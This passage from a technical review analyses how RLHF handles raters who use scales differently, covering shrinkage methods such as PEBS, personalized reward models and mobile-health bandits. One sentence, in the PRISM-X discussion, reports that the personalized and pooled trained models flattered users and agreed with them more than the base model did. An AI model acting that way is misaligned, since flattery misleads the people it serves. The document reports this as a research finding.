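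Such an overestimate can easily occur when each line is fitted to three points. If three answers have rewards within 0.1 of one another and the rater's scores happen to rise by 20 points across them, the fitted slope is about 200, while true slopes differ by only about 5. A few lines like this can inflate the estimated variance and raise every rater's ω. PEBS subtracts the average sampling variance, which should correct for this, but that average is erratic when a few raters dominate it. Replacing negative estimates with zero removes the worst underestimates but not the overestimates.

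A cautious trainer could apply a shrunken offset from a rater's first rating onward and keep the population's slope until that rater has supplied more data. PEBS doesn't use this rule, but the break-even point is much lower for offsets than for slopes, which supports it.

### Who does worse

PEBS was more accurate than the pooled line for 1,002 of the 1,394 raters and less accurate for the other 392 (28.1%). Raj describes this loss of accuracy as the usual effect of shrinkage on rare raters who really are extreme, and recommends checking how it affects minorities.

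However, the 28.1% are worse off with partial pooling than with pooling, and pooling should suit extreme raters least. By the error formula for a single user, partial pooling is worse than pooling when the rater's true offset is within √(ωV / (2 − ω)) of the population's. For a rater with 39 ratings in the fit, about the average in this test, that distance is 3.4 points. If offsets follow a normal distribution, about a quarter of raters are that close. Most of the 28.1% are therefore probably ordinary raters, for whom the population's line was already nearly right and a personal correction added noise.

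PEBS had lower error than a separate, unshrunk line for 77.3% of raters. The other 22.7% would have done at least as well with their own line, so a check for harm to minorities should look for them in that group. Unusual raters with few ratings are most at risk from shrinkage, because PEBS moves their estimates furthest.

### Other datasets and reward models

PRISM raters chose their own prompts, so a low offset might mean that a rater is strict or that the models answered that rater's questions badly. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) removes the second possibility by having 100 people rate the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100, with an example request to anchor each end of the scale. PEBS reduced the error there by 9.66%, slightly more than on PRISM, so raters still differ even when they share the same prompts and anchors.

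Oddly, in this replication, shrinking only the offsets or only the slopes made predictions on PluriHarms worse than pooling did, although shrinking both gave the full gain. Raj takes this as evidence that the two parts must be used together. But a better estimate of a rater's average should help by itself, as it does on PRISM, so the result may depend on how the offset-only and slope-only versions were built.

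The gain was only 1.21% on OASST2, a collection of scores by volunteer authors. It was 8.33% on the same dataset under another protocol, which used a different predictor and more authors. Gains across three reward models, including one from the Llama family, were positive on both PRISM and PluriHarms.

A trainer can forecast the gain from a small pilot. Replacing pooling with shrinkage is expected to reduce squared error by τ²ω for each quantity, with an extra factor of v for slopes. For offsets at 39 ratings, the reduction is about 103, which lowers the squared error from 651 to 548. Taking the square root gives a predicted error of 23.4 before counting the slopes. Raj's full forecast was within 0.2 percentage points of the observed gain on four datasets with continuous scores. The forecast uses a straight line with normally distributed noise, which is a poor model of the five-point preference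 scale in MultiPref. On that dataset, the forecast gain was 17.96% and the actual gain was 0.47%.

The worst failures came from an experiment in which Raj used five qualities that people had scored, such as coherence and verbosity, in place of individual raters. After training on coherence scores, PEBS reduced the error for coherence by 42% with one base model but increased it by 171% with Llama-3-8B and 110% with Yi-1.5-34B. In the two failures, the reward model gave nearly the same score to everything. That could matter because, under the slope formula, the data provide almost no information about the slope when v is close to zero, though Raj doesn't claim to have established the cause. Users can check for this by looking at the spread of the model's rewards before fitting a line to them.

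### Scale use or taste

PEBS treats αⱼ and βⱼ as scoring habits, but a slope also reflects taste. The slope equals the correlation between the rater's scores and the model's rewards times the ratio of their standard deviations. If the rewards have a standard deviation of 1, a rater whose scores have a standard deviation of 10 and a correlation of 0.5 with the rewards has a slope of 5. So does a rater with a standard deviation of 25 and a correlation of 0.2. The first rater uses little of the scale and broadly shares the average taste, while the second uses most of the scale and has different preferences. PEBS gives both the same correction. Dividing by each rater's standard deviation would distinguish them but would not show what the second rater prefers.

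Survey researchers have worked on this problem for decades. In *Overcoming scale usage heterogeneity*, Rossi, Gilula and Allenby (2001) modeled answers to a customer satisfaction survey with a location and a scale parameter for each respondent, estimated together in a hierarchical model. Their adjusted ratings tracked actual purchases more closely than the raw ones did. This is stronger evidence than a lower prediction error, because purchases don't depend on how people use a rating scale. Their model also handles rating scales with only a few options, which PEBS does not.

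Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, object that methods of this kind estimate scale use from the same answers they are meant to correct. If somebody reports high satisfaction on every question, these methods can't distinguish a generous scorer from a happy person. They propose adding calibration questions with the same true answer for everyone, such as how dark a circle is. About 3,350 people answered 18 of these on a slider from 0 to 100. Apart from random error, each person's answers were close to a linear transformation of everyone else's, which supports the linear form used in PEBS.

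Benjamin and colleagues found that correcting for scale use and random error reduced the variance of reported well-being between people by more than half. If people who rate language models are similar, much of the variance in raw scores between users does not reflect differences in how well the policy serves them. However, the study also found that adjusted scores for individuals are biased and noisy when there are few calibration questions, so it estimates averages and variances for whole populations. To correct each user's scores, a trainer would need many calibration questions or would have to shrink the adjusted scores.

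Demographic groups are a poor substitute for individual data. Raj tested whether age, gender, region, education, politics or fluency in English predicted raters' slopes and offsets. Only the link between gender and offset remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and it explained 1.8% of the variance. In PluriHarms, raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variance in harm ratings, or 6.9% with interactions between traits. Benjamin and colleagues found that scale use varies much more within demographic groups than between them. Clusters based on age and sex, like those in the film experiment with P-GRPO, would therefore remove little of the difference in scale use.

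Some ratings may reflect neither how a rater uses the scale nor what they prefer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for PRISM raters who had scored nearly identical items more than once. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs. One rater gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same reply to "Hello". In 44 of the pairs, the prompt, answer and model were identical, and the researchers classified 25 of those as showing no real preference.

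PEBS uses one noise variance for everyone, so it gives the same offset weight to an erratic rater and a steady one with equally many ratings. Estimating a separate noise variance for each rater, and shrinking those estimates as geneticists shrink their variance estimates, would let PEBS give more weight to the steady rater's offset. But erratic raters also differ from steady ones in their average scores. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The population mean towards which PEBS shrinks therefore depends on how many erratic raters are included.

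### From better predictions to a better policy

If a rater's slope is positive, a higher reward always means a higher predicted score. PEBS can therefore change how strongly a rater is predicted to prefer one answer to another, but not the order of the answers, so the top answer stays the same however many are compared. On PRISM, the pooled and shrunken lines both picked the rater's preferred answer in 68.34% of pairs.

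PEBS also has no effect on ordinary GRPO when each group belongs to one rater, because GRPO already removes that rater's offset and scale. PEBS can matter only if the trainer uses a mean or standard deviation from outside the group, or doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Even then, it does the opposite of normalizing by user. It converts a common reward into each rater's own units, so using its predictions as rewards would give more influence to raters with steep slopes.

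Raj argues that training depends on the size of rewards as well as their order. For example, a standard loss for reward models turns the difference between two rewards into a probability that the rater prefers the first. PEBS reduced this loss by 5.7% on average, although the typical pair hardly changed. Raj attributes the gain to a few raters with unusual offsets. But the same rater scored both answers in each pair, so the offset cancels, and only the slopes can have produced the gain.

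Two experiments come closer to policy training. In the first, Raj trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies. Training with the uncorrected reward collapsed once the policy had moved a certain distance from its starting point, while training with the corrected reward remained stable. A judge's scores were 2.16 higher for the corrected run. The calibration may explain the difference, but so may a change in the reward's scale. PPO usually balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so halving the reward has the same effect as doubling the penalty. A run with the uncorrected reward, rescaled to the same spread as the corrected one, would distinguish between the two explanations.

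The second experiment used the corrected rewards to relabel the better answer in each preference pair, then trained new policies on those labels with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs without a separate reward model. Accuracy on pairs from users outside the training data rose by 8.81 points for Llama-3-8B in one run, and by an average of 12.90 points for Mistral-7B over seven runs.

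These are the largest policy gains Raj reports, but it is unclear what calibration contributed. For a rater with a positive slope, the corrected and uncorrected rewards always rank the same answer higher, so they would produce the same labels. The benefit may come from replacing people's inconsistent choices with the reward model's more consistent ones. The test users were also new to the policy, so the gains are not evidence that the policy adapted to individuals.

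A test with the original raters suggests that individual data adds much less. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back two years later to talk to four models without knowing which was which. One was an ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Another was trained with DPO on everyone's pooled PRISM preferences, and a third also learned a representation of each participant. Participants rated the pooled model 4.3 points above the ordinary one on a 100-point scale, and the personalized model 1.5 points above the pooled one.

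This is the reverse of PEBS, where separating the raters gave most of the gain. Knowing a rater's offset helps predict their scores, but writing an answer they like requires knowing their taste, and pairwise comparisons contain no offset. The higher ratings also came with a drawback, since both trained models flattered people and agreed with them more than the ordinary model did.

### Rewards that move during training

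PRISM's scores describe answers that 21 models wrote in late 2023, with instructions to stay under about 50 words. A policy in training soon produces different answers, and the line fitted to the old ones has to extend beyond its data. For a separate line, the sampling variance of a predicted score is

(σ²/n) × (1 + d²/v)

where d is the distance between the new answer's reward and the average reward of the answers that the rater scored. At two standard deviations above that average, the variance is five times what it is at the average.

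Slopes also matter more as rewards rise. Across PRISM raters, true slopes have a standard deviation of about 5 points per unit of reward, and offsets have a standard deviation of about 11 points. Once the policy earns two units more than the old answers, differences in slope spread raters' expected scores about as much as differences in offset do. The small gain from slopes in the PRISM test is therefore weak evidence of their value late in training. The linear fit must also break down eventually, because no rater can give more than 100.

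The shared reward model has the same weakness. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a reward model fitted to the first policy's answers generally becomes inconsistent as the policy changes, even with unlimited data. Correcting each rater's scale can't fix a wrong ranking. A correct ranking also doesn't guarantee fast learning. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model can make a policy learn arbitrarily slowly if it gives the policy's current answers nearly equal rewards. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025) found only weak correlations, from 0.08 to 0.31, between the accuracy of personalized reward models and that of the policies they steered.

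Raters can also change over time. Benjamin and colleagues repeated their calibration questions after a median of seven weeks and estimated that about 90% of the variance in how widely people spread their scores was persistent, but only about half of the variance in how high they score. If the same holds for PRISM raters, even a perfectly measured offset should get a weight of only about 0.5 seven weeks later. Raj's test on later scores doesn't show whether offsets last that long, because the whole PRISM task took participants 70 minutes on average. Stated preferences seem to last longer. In PRISM-X, 92% of participants agreed that the description of ideal AI behavior they had written two years earlier still reflected their preferences.

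A developer can collect new ratings during training and fit the next reward model to ratings of the current policy's answers. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) analyzes this loop. If the developer discards scores for outdated answers, each rater's count restarts at zero, and the threshold of about five ratings applies again in every round.

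## Personalized reward models: sharing data before normalization

A personalized reward model can rank the same answers differently for different people, whereas correcting for how each rater uses a scale usually doesn't change which answer that rater is predicted to prefer. Several research teams therefore do their partial pooling in the reward model. They use everyone's data to learn what users have in common, then fit a few parameters for each user. If the same user's version of the model scores all the answers in a group, ordinary GRPO can normalize the rewards without a record of that user's past rewards.

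Most of these models learn from comparisons, in which a user picks the better of two answers. They assume the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in reward into a probability:

P(user u prefers y₁ to y₂) = logistic(rᵤ(y₁) − rᵤ(y₂)), with logistic(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d))

When the difference is 0, the user picks each answer half the time. The user picks the better one 73% of the time when the difference is 1 and 95% of the time when it is 3.

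| Design | What users share | What differs between users | Comparisons used for a new user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden variable | Two networks and a prior | A distribution over a short vector | 2–8 |
| Reward features | Learned features of answers | One weight per feature | 10–30 |
| Prototypes | Typical users and a scoring model | Closeness to each typical user | Whatever history exists |
| In-context adaptation | The whole network | Examples in the network's input | 4–16 |

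### A hidden variable with a prior

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, introduced an early design of this kind, VPL. One network, the encoder, reads a few of a user's comparisons and produces a normal distribution over a vector z, which represents the user's tastes. A second network takes an answer and a sample of z and returns a reward. Training maximizes

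(log-probability of the user's choices) − β × (distance between the user's distribution and the prior)

All users share one prior distribution over z. When a user's comparisons provide little information, the encoder can reduce the penalty by keeping its output close to the prior, and the model then treats that user as typical. The penalty therefore has the same effect as the shrinkage weight, and β sets its strength.

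In the language experiments, however, Poddar and colleagues set β to 0.0001 on one dataset and 0 on the other. When β is 0, the prior has no influence, so all the pooling on that dataset came from the shared networks.

Poddar and colleagues built the dataset with β at 0 from UltraFeedback, a collection of answers with separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. One simulated user always preferred the more helpful answer and another the more honest one, and the dataset kept only the pairs on which they disagreed. A pooled model can't beat 50% on such pairs, and the one they tested scored 49.8%, while VPL scored 74.8%. With four simulated users, who sometimes agreed, the pooled model scored 53.5% and VPL 61.5%. With only one user, VPL did as well as an ordinary reward model (77.2% and 77.0%), so its additional network didn't lower accuracy.

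### Rewards without a common scale

Comparisons don't fully determine a user's rewards. Adding a constant to all of them leaves every difference unchanged, so any constant fits the data equally well. The scale of the rewards reflects how consistently the user chooses, which may not match how much the user cares. If a user's choices are perfectly consistent, larger differences always fit the data better, so the scale depends on when training stops and on any penalty for large rewards.

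Poddar and colleagues found that VPL's rewards had very different scales for different users. If one policy learns from all of them and the trainer doesn't divide by a standard deviation, a user whose rewards are ten times as large contributes gradients ten times as large to the shared parameters. Their example shows a milder problem, because the rewards it compares, 100 and 50 for one user and 50 and 0 for another, differ only by a constant that any baseline would remove.

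Their remedy replaces an answer's reward with its expected win probability, meaning the average chance that the user would prefer it to another answer:

new reward of y = average over comparison answers y′ of logistic(rᵤ(y) − rᵤ(y′))

The comparison set is a fixed sample from the existing data. The table applies the formula to three users who rank three answers in the same order, with those three answers as the comparison set. An answer's chance against itself counts as 0.5.

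| User | Original rewards | Gap between best and worst | Win probabilities | New gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 0.2, 0, −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.55, 0.50, 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Fairly consistent | 2, 0, −2 | 4 | 0.79, 0.50, 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Completely consistent | 20, 0, −20 | 40 | 0.83, 0.50, 0.17 | 0.67 |

The completely consistent user's gap was ten times the fairly consistent user's, but after rescaling it is only 16% larger. The fairly consistent user's gap is still almost six times the hesitant user's, because the logistic curve is nearly straight for small differences. The rescaling therefore stops a few users with huge rewards from dominating, but it doesn't give all users equal influence. Influence is nearly equal among very consistent users, because each answer's win probability approaches its percentile in the comparison set, and percentiles have the same spread for every user.

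GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group, so when each group belongs to one user, it already removes that user's reward scale. Rescaling each user's rewards therefore matters most to trainers who skip this division or who use a standard deviation shared between users.

Poddar and colleagues compared several kinds of scaling by training policies for a simulated maze in which users wanted to reach different places. Win probabilities gave the highest success rate. Dividing by the maximum reward did worse in the maze but about as well in a simulated robot-arm task. Dividing by the average reward for each value of z was "catastrophic", which they attribute to bias. The arbitrary constant could explain this simply, because it can make the average negative. For example, rewards of 2, 0 and −3 have a mean of −1/3, and dividing by it gives −6, 0 and 9, so the worst answer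 becomes the best. They did not test dividing by the standard deviation, which is never negative and doesn't depend on the constant.

### Shared features and a few weights

A simpler design makes each user's reward a weighted sum:

rᵤ(y) = wᵤ₁φ₁(y) + wᵤ₂φ₂(y) + … + wᵤₖφₖ(y)

The features φ are numbers that a network computes from the prompt and the answer, and the weights w measure how much the user likes or dislikes each feature. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) learn the features and the raters' weights together. For a new user, they keep the features fixed and fit only the weights, using ordinary logistic regression.

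Barreto and colleagues tested the design on 500 new simulated users, each of whom liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of an answer, such as its length. After 10 comparisons from a user, the model correctly predicted about 70% of that user's other choices. As a control, they took a reward model trained on pooled data and refitted its last layer for each new user. This did no better than the pooled model without refitting. A model trained without distinguishing between raters may therefore discard the information needed to tell them apart, and later calibration of individual raters cannot restore it.

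Barreto and colleagues also derived a bound on the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on the whole population. With m users and n comparisons from each, the main term is proportional to the square root of

(within-user variance / n + between-user variance) / m

These are variances of the prediction loss, not the reward, but they play the same roles as σ² and τ². More comparisons per user reduce only the within-user part, so for a fixed total number of comparisons, the expression is smaller when they are spread over more users. Suppose the within-user variance is 0.09, the between-user variance is 0.01 and the developer can collect 10,000 comparisons. The expression is 0.000109 with 100 users who make 100 comparisons each, and 0.000014 with 2,000 users who make five each. Separate normalization statistics instead need many rewards from each user, since only a user's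 own rewards can improve that user's statistics. The bound doesn't imply that five comparisons are enough to fit a user's weights.

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, arrived independently at the same weighted sum. Their method, PReF, adds a penalty of β/2 times the sum of the squared weights, which is equivalent to a normal prior centered on zero. In the simplest case, with one feature on which the two answers always differ by 1, each comparison supplies a precision of at most 1/4. The weight on the user's own data is then roughly

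ω = n / (n + 4β)

With β at 1, this is 0.5 after four comparisons and 0.9 after 36. The penalty shrinks users towards having no preferences, so a user who has made no comparisons gets a reward of zero for every answer. Ordinary partial pooling would shrink users towards the population's average weights, which would give that user an average person's preferences.

The penalty also shrinks a user's rewards when that user has few comparisons. New users therefore have little influence on the policy if the trainer doesn't divide by a standard deviation. Dividing by each user's or group's own standard deviation undoes this, because rewards based on a rough guess about a new user get the same spread as rewards based on a well-established preference.

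Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF with VPL on simulated users who each had two traits, such as liking short or formal answers. They measured how often the personalized answers beat the original model's.

| Method | 5 comparisons | 10 comparisons | 20 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPL | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| PReF | 77% | 83% | 85% |

VPL matched PReF with five comparisons but stopped improving after ten. Fitting a separate reward model for each user required about 25 times as much data as PReF to reach the same accuracy. PReF also selects questions to reduce uncertainty about the user's weights, and 15 selected questions worked better than 40 random ones.

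Shenfeld and colleagues then recruited 28 volunteers, who each made 15 comparisons to train their weights and 15 more as a test. They preferred the personalized answer to GPT-4o's original in 67% of the test pairs, with a 95% confidence interval from 57% to 77%. Some of that gain may come from changes that most people like. Showing volunteers answers tailored to somebody else would have separated this effect from the effect of personalization.

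### Prototypes and clusters

A designer can also assume that users fall into a limited number of types. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) analyze both this approach and the use of shared features with user-specific weights. They treat each as a compromise between the bias of pooling data and the variance of separating it.

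*Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha, 2026) divided 21 people who had judged summaries of Reddit posts into two clusters. A single reward model for everyone predicted 52.1% of choices, and separate models for the two clusters predicted 53.2% and 52.7%. All three results are close to guessing, so the gain is weak evidence for the clusters.

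*P-GenRM*, which Zhang, Lin and Wu of Alibaba presented in 2026, uses types more flexibly. Its reward model writes a description of the user, turns it into a scoring guide for the current request, and scores the answers step by step. K-means provides the initial prototypes, which training then refines. To score an answer, the model samples several scoring guides for the user and combines them with guides from similar users. This is a form of partial pooling that pulls each user's score toward those of similar users rather than toward an overall average.

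The 8-billion-parameter version beat 70-billion-parameter baselines on preferences from PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Sampling more guides and borrowing from similar users together added about 3%, so most of the lead over the baselines came from other parts of the design.

### Learning a user from examples in the input

In-context adaptation predicts a new user's next choice with a network that takes some of their comparisons as input, without fitting any parameters to that user. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, prove that a simple version of this method can stay wrong about some users, however many comparisons it is given.

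If two answers differ in reward by d, and the user's choice is coded as +1 for the better answer and −1 for the worse, the average choice is tanh(d/2). Doubling the strength of the preference from d = 4 to d = 8 raises this average only from 0.96 to 0.999. The network in the proof has a single layer that averages the choices, weighted by the differences between the answers, and multiplies the result by a fixed matrix. No fixed matrix can correct for the way the average choice levels off as preferences get stronger, so a matrix that works for the training users can fail for others.

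Sun and colleagues conclude that comparisons alone are fundamentally insufficient, but their theorem is about that simple network. Reward-feature methods recover a user's weights from comparisons by using logistic regression, which inverts the same logistic curve.

Their remedy is to record how long the user takes to choose. In a standard model of decision-making, people accumulate noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold, and the average time is tanh(d/2)/(2d), where d is the strength of the preference. This time falls from 0.12 to 0.06 when d rises from 4 to 8. Dividing the average choice by the average time gives exactly 2d, so response times help measure the strength of a preference when choices alone give little information about it.

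The table shows the single-layer network's accuracy on simulated users, who came either from the population used in training or from a different one.

| Input | Familiar population | Different population |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 93.6% | 78.3% |
| Choices and response times | 87.8% | 89.1% |

Response times improved predictions for unfamiliar users but worsened them for familiar ones. Familiar users are exchangeable with those in training, so what the network learned about the population applies well to them. In data from 42 people choosing between foods, accuracy with 16 examples from unfamiliar participants was 63.1% without response times and 70.5% with them.

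Response times still don't put users on a common scale. A cautious person who waits for more evidence takes longer and chooses more consistently, and the model can't distinguish this higher evidence threshold from larger differences in reward. With language models, response times would also depend on the length of the answers, because people have to read them.

### When users differ enough to separate them

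*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on three datasets with different amounts of disagreement. The users in P-SOUPS are simulated and have opposite tastes in expertise, detail and style. In Personal-LLM, the users are eight existing reward models. In TL;DR, they are five people who judged summaries of Reddit posts. The accuracies below come from the largest training sets.

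| | P-SOUPS | Personal-LLM | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with any disagreement | 100% | 87% | 49% |
| Majority vote's accuracy, by user | 51–59% | 33–93% | 81–87% |
| One pooled reward model | 49% | 74% | 64% |
| A separate model per user | 80% | 86% | 62% |
| VPL | 62% | 74% | 64% |
| Personalized RM | 86% | 88% | 68% |

Personalized RM learns a vector for each user and trains one model to predict each choice both with that user's vector and with a generic one. A fixed weight balances the two objectives. On P-SOUPS, it was 36 points more accurate than a model with the user's ID in its prompt, which did no better than guessing. Sharing data this way gained up to 6 points over separate models.

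On TL;DR, separate models did slightly worse than a pooled model, even though the raters disagreed on about half of the pairs. Dong and colleagues explain such results by the "room for personalization", the gap between a pooled model's accuracy and the consistency of users' own choices. They estimate that people are at most about 90% consistent, and a majority vote already predicts each TL;DR rater's choices 81% to 87% of the time, so personalization could add at most 3 to 9 points. The vote's accuracy is somewhat inflated because each rater's own choice is part of the vote. Five raters choosing at random would each match the majority 69% of the time. Still, the pooled model's accuracy is only 64%, so far below the vote's that a better model of the shared taste would probably help more than separating the raters.

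For personalization to help, disagreement between users also has to change which answer is best. Barreto and colleagues show this with a game in which a player picks one of two answers and scores if the user prefers it. Suppose half the users prefer the first answer with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.6. The first answer is the best choice for everyone, so knowing who the user is doesn't help. If the second half instead prefers it with probability 0.3, always picking the first answer succeeds 60% of the time, while picking the answer each user is more likely to prefer succeeds 80%. A developer can check for such reversals in a pilot study by having several users judge the same pairs more than once.

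When users have opposite preferences, sharing works only with enough data. With 1,000 comparisons from P-SOUPS, separate models reached 74% and Personalized RM only 55%. This reverses the usual rule that sharing helps most when data are scarce. The shared model may need more data to learn which users to separate, and until it learns this, it averages their opposite preferences.

In the results by user on Personal-LLM, Personalized RM raised average accuracy to 84%, from about 81% with separate models, but lowered the eighth user's accuracy from 71% to 57%. This user agrees with the majority only 33% of the time. Shrinkage theory predicts this pattern. VPL had exactly the same accuracy as the pooled model for all eight users, including 35% for the eighth. After training, its predictions evidently did not depend on the hidden variable, which amounts to an ω of 0 for everyone.

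GPO (unrelated to GRPO) worked best for new users. It takes a user's comparisons as input. On Personal-LLM it reached 83% with 30 comparisons, close to the 85% of a separate model trained on a full dataset. Fine-tuning the pooled model on the same 30 comparisons lowered its score from 74% to 71%. But GPO scored only 51% on P-SOUPS, so how well it works depends on the population.

### Losses in safety and reasoning

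Dong and colleagues also measured how personalization affects a reward model's other abilities. They started from a model that already handled safety and reasoning well, trained it further on each dataset, and tested it on RewardBench, which measures whether a reward model scores good answers higher than bad ones.

| Reward model | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 92% | 84% |
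| Pooled, Personal-LLM | 83% | 75% |
| Separate, Personal-LLM | 88% | 83% |
| Pooled, P-SOUPS | 70% | 58% |
| Separate, P-SOUPS | 82% | 77% |

They put these losses at up to 20% and call them a "personalization tax". But in their figures, the pooled models lost more than the separate ones on both datasets, and the separate models lost nothing on TL;DR. The damage therefore seems to come from training on these preferences, particularly when they conflict, and separating the users reduced it. Personalized reward models still need to be checked before use, because a drop from 92% to 82% would matter in a policy trained on one.

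### From predicted preferences to a trained policy

Nearly all these experiments measure how well a model predicts choices, and earlier work found only weak correlations between that accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy. Barreto and colleagues also used their model to pick the best of up to 40 existing answers, but that choice depends only on the order of the rewards, so it can't reveal problems with their scale. Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba trained a policy with P-GenRM's rewards, but they did so to test the reward model, not to compare normalizations. The maze experiment compared normalizations, though with a simulated agent that learned from recorded data. The film experiment compared VPL with P-GRPO, but no run combined the two.

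A direct test would train four policies with the same fixed personalized reward model. The first would use rewards divided by the group's standard deviation, the second by the user's, the third by one shared across users, and the fourth would use undivided rewards. The experimenter could also multiply one user's rewards by ten, which should barely change the first two policies but move the other two towards that user's preferences where users disagree.

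## Health trials that learn from many users at once

Health researchers have already built algorithms that learn from rewards and partially pool across users, and have run them with people. Their phone apps use these algorithms to time prompts, such as a suggestion to take a short walk or a message that supports cutting down on cannabis. The researchers have to choose between pooling and separating users because each user supplies little data, users respond differently, and too many prompts can drive people away. They pool estimates of how people respond to a prompt, not the mean and standard deviation that normalize a reward.

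### How an app decides whether to send a prompt

Most of these apps use a contextual bandit, an algorithm that observes a situation, chooses an action and then receives a reward. In HeartSteps, a series of trials to encourage walking, the situation includes the user's location and recent activity. The action is whether to send a suggestion, and the reward is the logarithm of the user's step count over the next 30 minutes.

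The algorithm has to try both actions to learn which is better, and Thompson sampling is a common way to do this. The algorithm keeps a probability distribution for the effect of a suggestion in the current situation, draws a random value from it, and sends the suggestion if that value is positive. The chance of sending therefore equals the probability, given the data so far, that sending is better. If the estimated effect is 0.1, the app sends the suggestion 69% of the time when the standard error is 0.2, and 98% of the time when it is 0.05. Researchers usually limit these probabilities, for example to between 10% and 80%, so that the algorithm keeps learning.

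Other users' data reduce the uncertainty sooner. But if those users respond differently, the algorithm becomes confident about the wrong effect.

### How IntelligentPooling sets the amount of sharing

Tomkins, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *IntelligentPooling*, model the reward as a weighted sum of features of the situation and the action. They split each user's weights into two parts:

user's weights = population's weights + user's personal deviation

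The deviations have a mean of zero, and their variance corresponds to τ² in the shrinkage formula. The algorithm regularly re-estimates this variance and the noise variance by finding the values that make all the observed rewards most probable. If users respond alike, the estimated variance of the deviations falls and the algorithm shares more information across users.

The table applies their formula for two users to an invented case. A newcomer has four observations of a suggestion's effect, averaging 1, and an established user has 40, averaging 0. The noise variance is 4, and the population's effect has a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of 1.

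| Variance of the deviations | Estimate for the newcomer | Estimate for the established user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pooled) | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Very large (separate) | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The choice of variance matters far more for the newcomer.

### Results in simulated populations

Tomkins and colleagues built a simulator from the first HeartSteps trial, in which 41 inactive adults took part for six weeks. Each simulated trial had 32 users, who joined at different times and stayed for ten weeks. The simulated app chose between a suggestion to be active for about three minutes and a 30-second message about sitting less. The researchers ran 50 trials for each of three populations. In the first, all users responded alike, in the second, they belonged to two hidden groups, and in the third, responses varied smoothly from person to person.

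The researchers compared IntelligentPooling with a single model for all users, a separate model for each user, and Gang of Bandits, an earlier method that shares data between users who are known to be similar. They measured regret, the expected reward lost by choosing the worse action.

A single model for all users did very well when users were alike, but its regret grew as they differed more. Separate models for each user learned so slowly that they approached the single model's performance only in the smoothly varying population, where users differed most. IntelligentPooling matched the single model when users were alike and had lower regret than Gang of Bandits throughout. An earlier version of the work, *Rapidly Personalizing Mobile Health Treatment Policies with Limited Data* (Tomkins, Liao and colleagues, 2020), reported that IntelligentPooling's regret was 26% below the state of the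 art, averaged over the simulated populations.

In the population with two groups, sending the activity suggestion was the better choice in 75% of situations for one group and 25% for the other. The last row of the table follows from those shares and the simulator's rule that the probability of sending the suggestion must stay between 10% and 80%.

| Method | Sent to the group it usually helps | Sent to the other group | Gap (points) |
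|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everybody | 49% | 46% | 3 |
| One model per user | 65% | 49% | 16 |
| Gang of Bandits | 57% | 35% | 22 |
| IntelligentPooling | 59% | 36% | 23 |
| Best possible | 62.5% | 27.5% | 35 |

IntelligentPooling and Gang of Bandits separated the groups about equally well. Gang of Bandits requires a map of which users resemble one another, and Tomkins and colleagues gave it the true map with false links added at half strength. Its regret, and therefore the 26%, depends partly on how much they distorted the map. The setup also favored IntelligentPooling, which allowed personal deviations only in the overall response and the effect of location, the same two ways the simulated users differed.

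### The HeartSteps pilot

Tomkins and colleagues then used IntelligentPooling for ten participants in a later, 90-day HeartSteps trial. The algorithm also learned from the ten people who had enrolled before them. With five decision times a day, each participant had 450 possible decisions, but the app could use only about 23% of them, or roughly 100. For example, it could not use times when the person was already active or the phone had no connection. Because there were so few people, the researchers allowed each user only two personal deviations from the shared model.

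The algorithm ran reliably and sent about one suggestion every five days. Estimated effects were positive for some participants and negative for others. The researchers also fitted separate models and a single model to the same data. The separate models gave more varied but much less certain estimates, which barely moved from their starting values. The single model would probably have sent one participant too many suggestions.

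The pilot could not show that partial pooling made anyone more active, because no comparison group used another algorithm. The average log step count was 4.47 after a suggestion and 3.65 when none was sent, but the algorithm chose when to send suggestions, so the difference doesn't measure their effect.

Even the differences between participants may be due to chance. Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *Did we personalize?*, using data from 91 HeartSteps users. For one user, the algorithm consistently predicted a better response when recent activity had been steady. Such a pattern can arise this way because the algorithm's random choices determine what data it sees next. To test for this, the researchers simulate users whose responses don't follow the pattern, rerun the algorithm many times and check how often an equally striking pattern appears. A trainer could use the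 same test before concluding that a policy has adapted to particular users.

### reBandit and cannabis use

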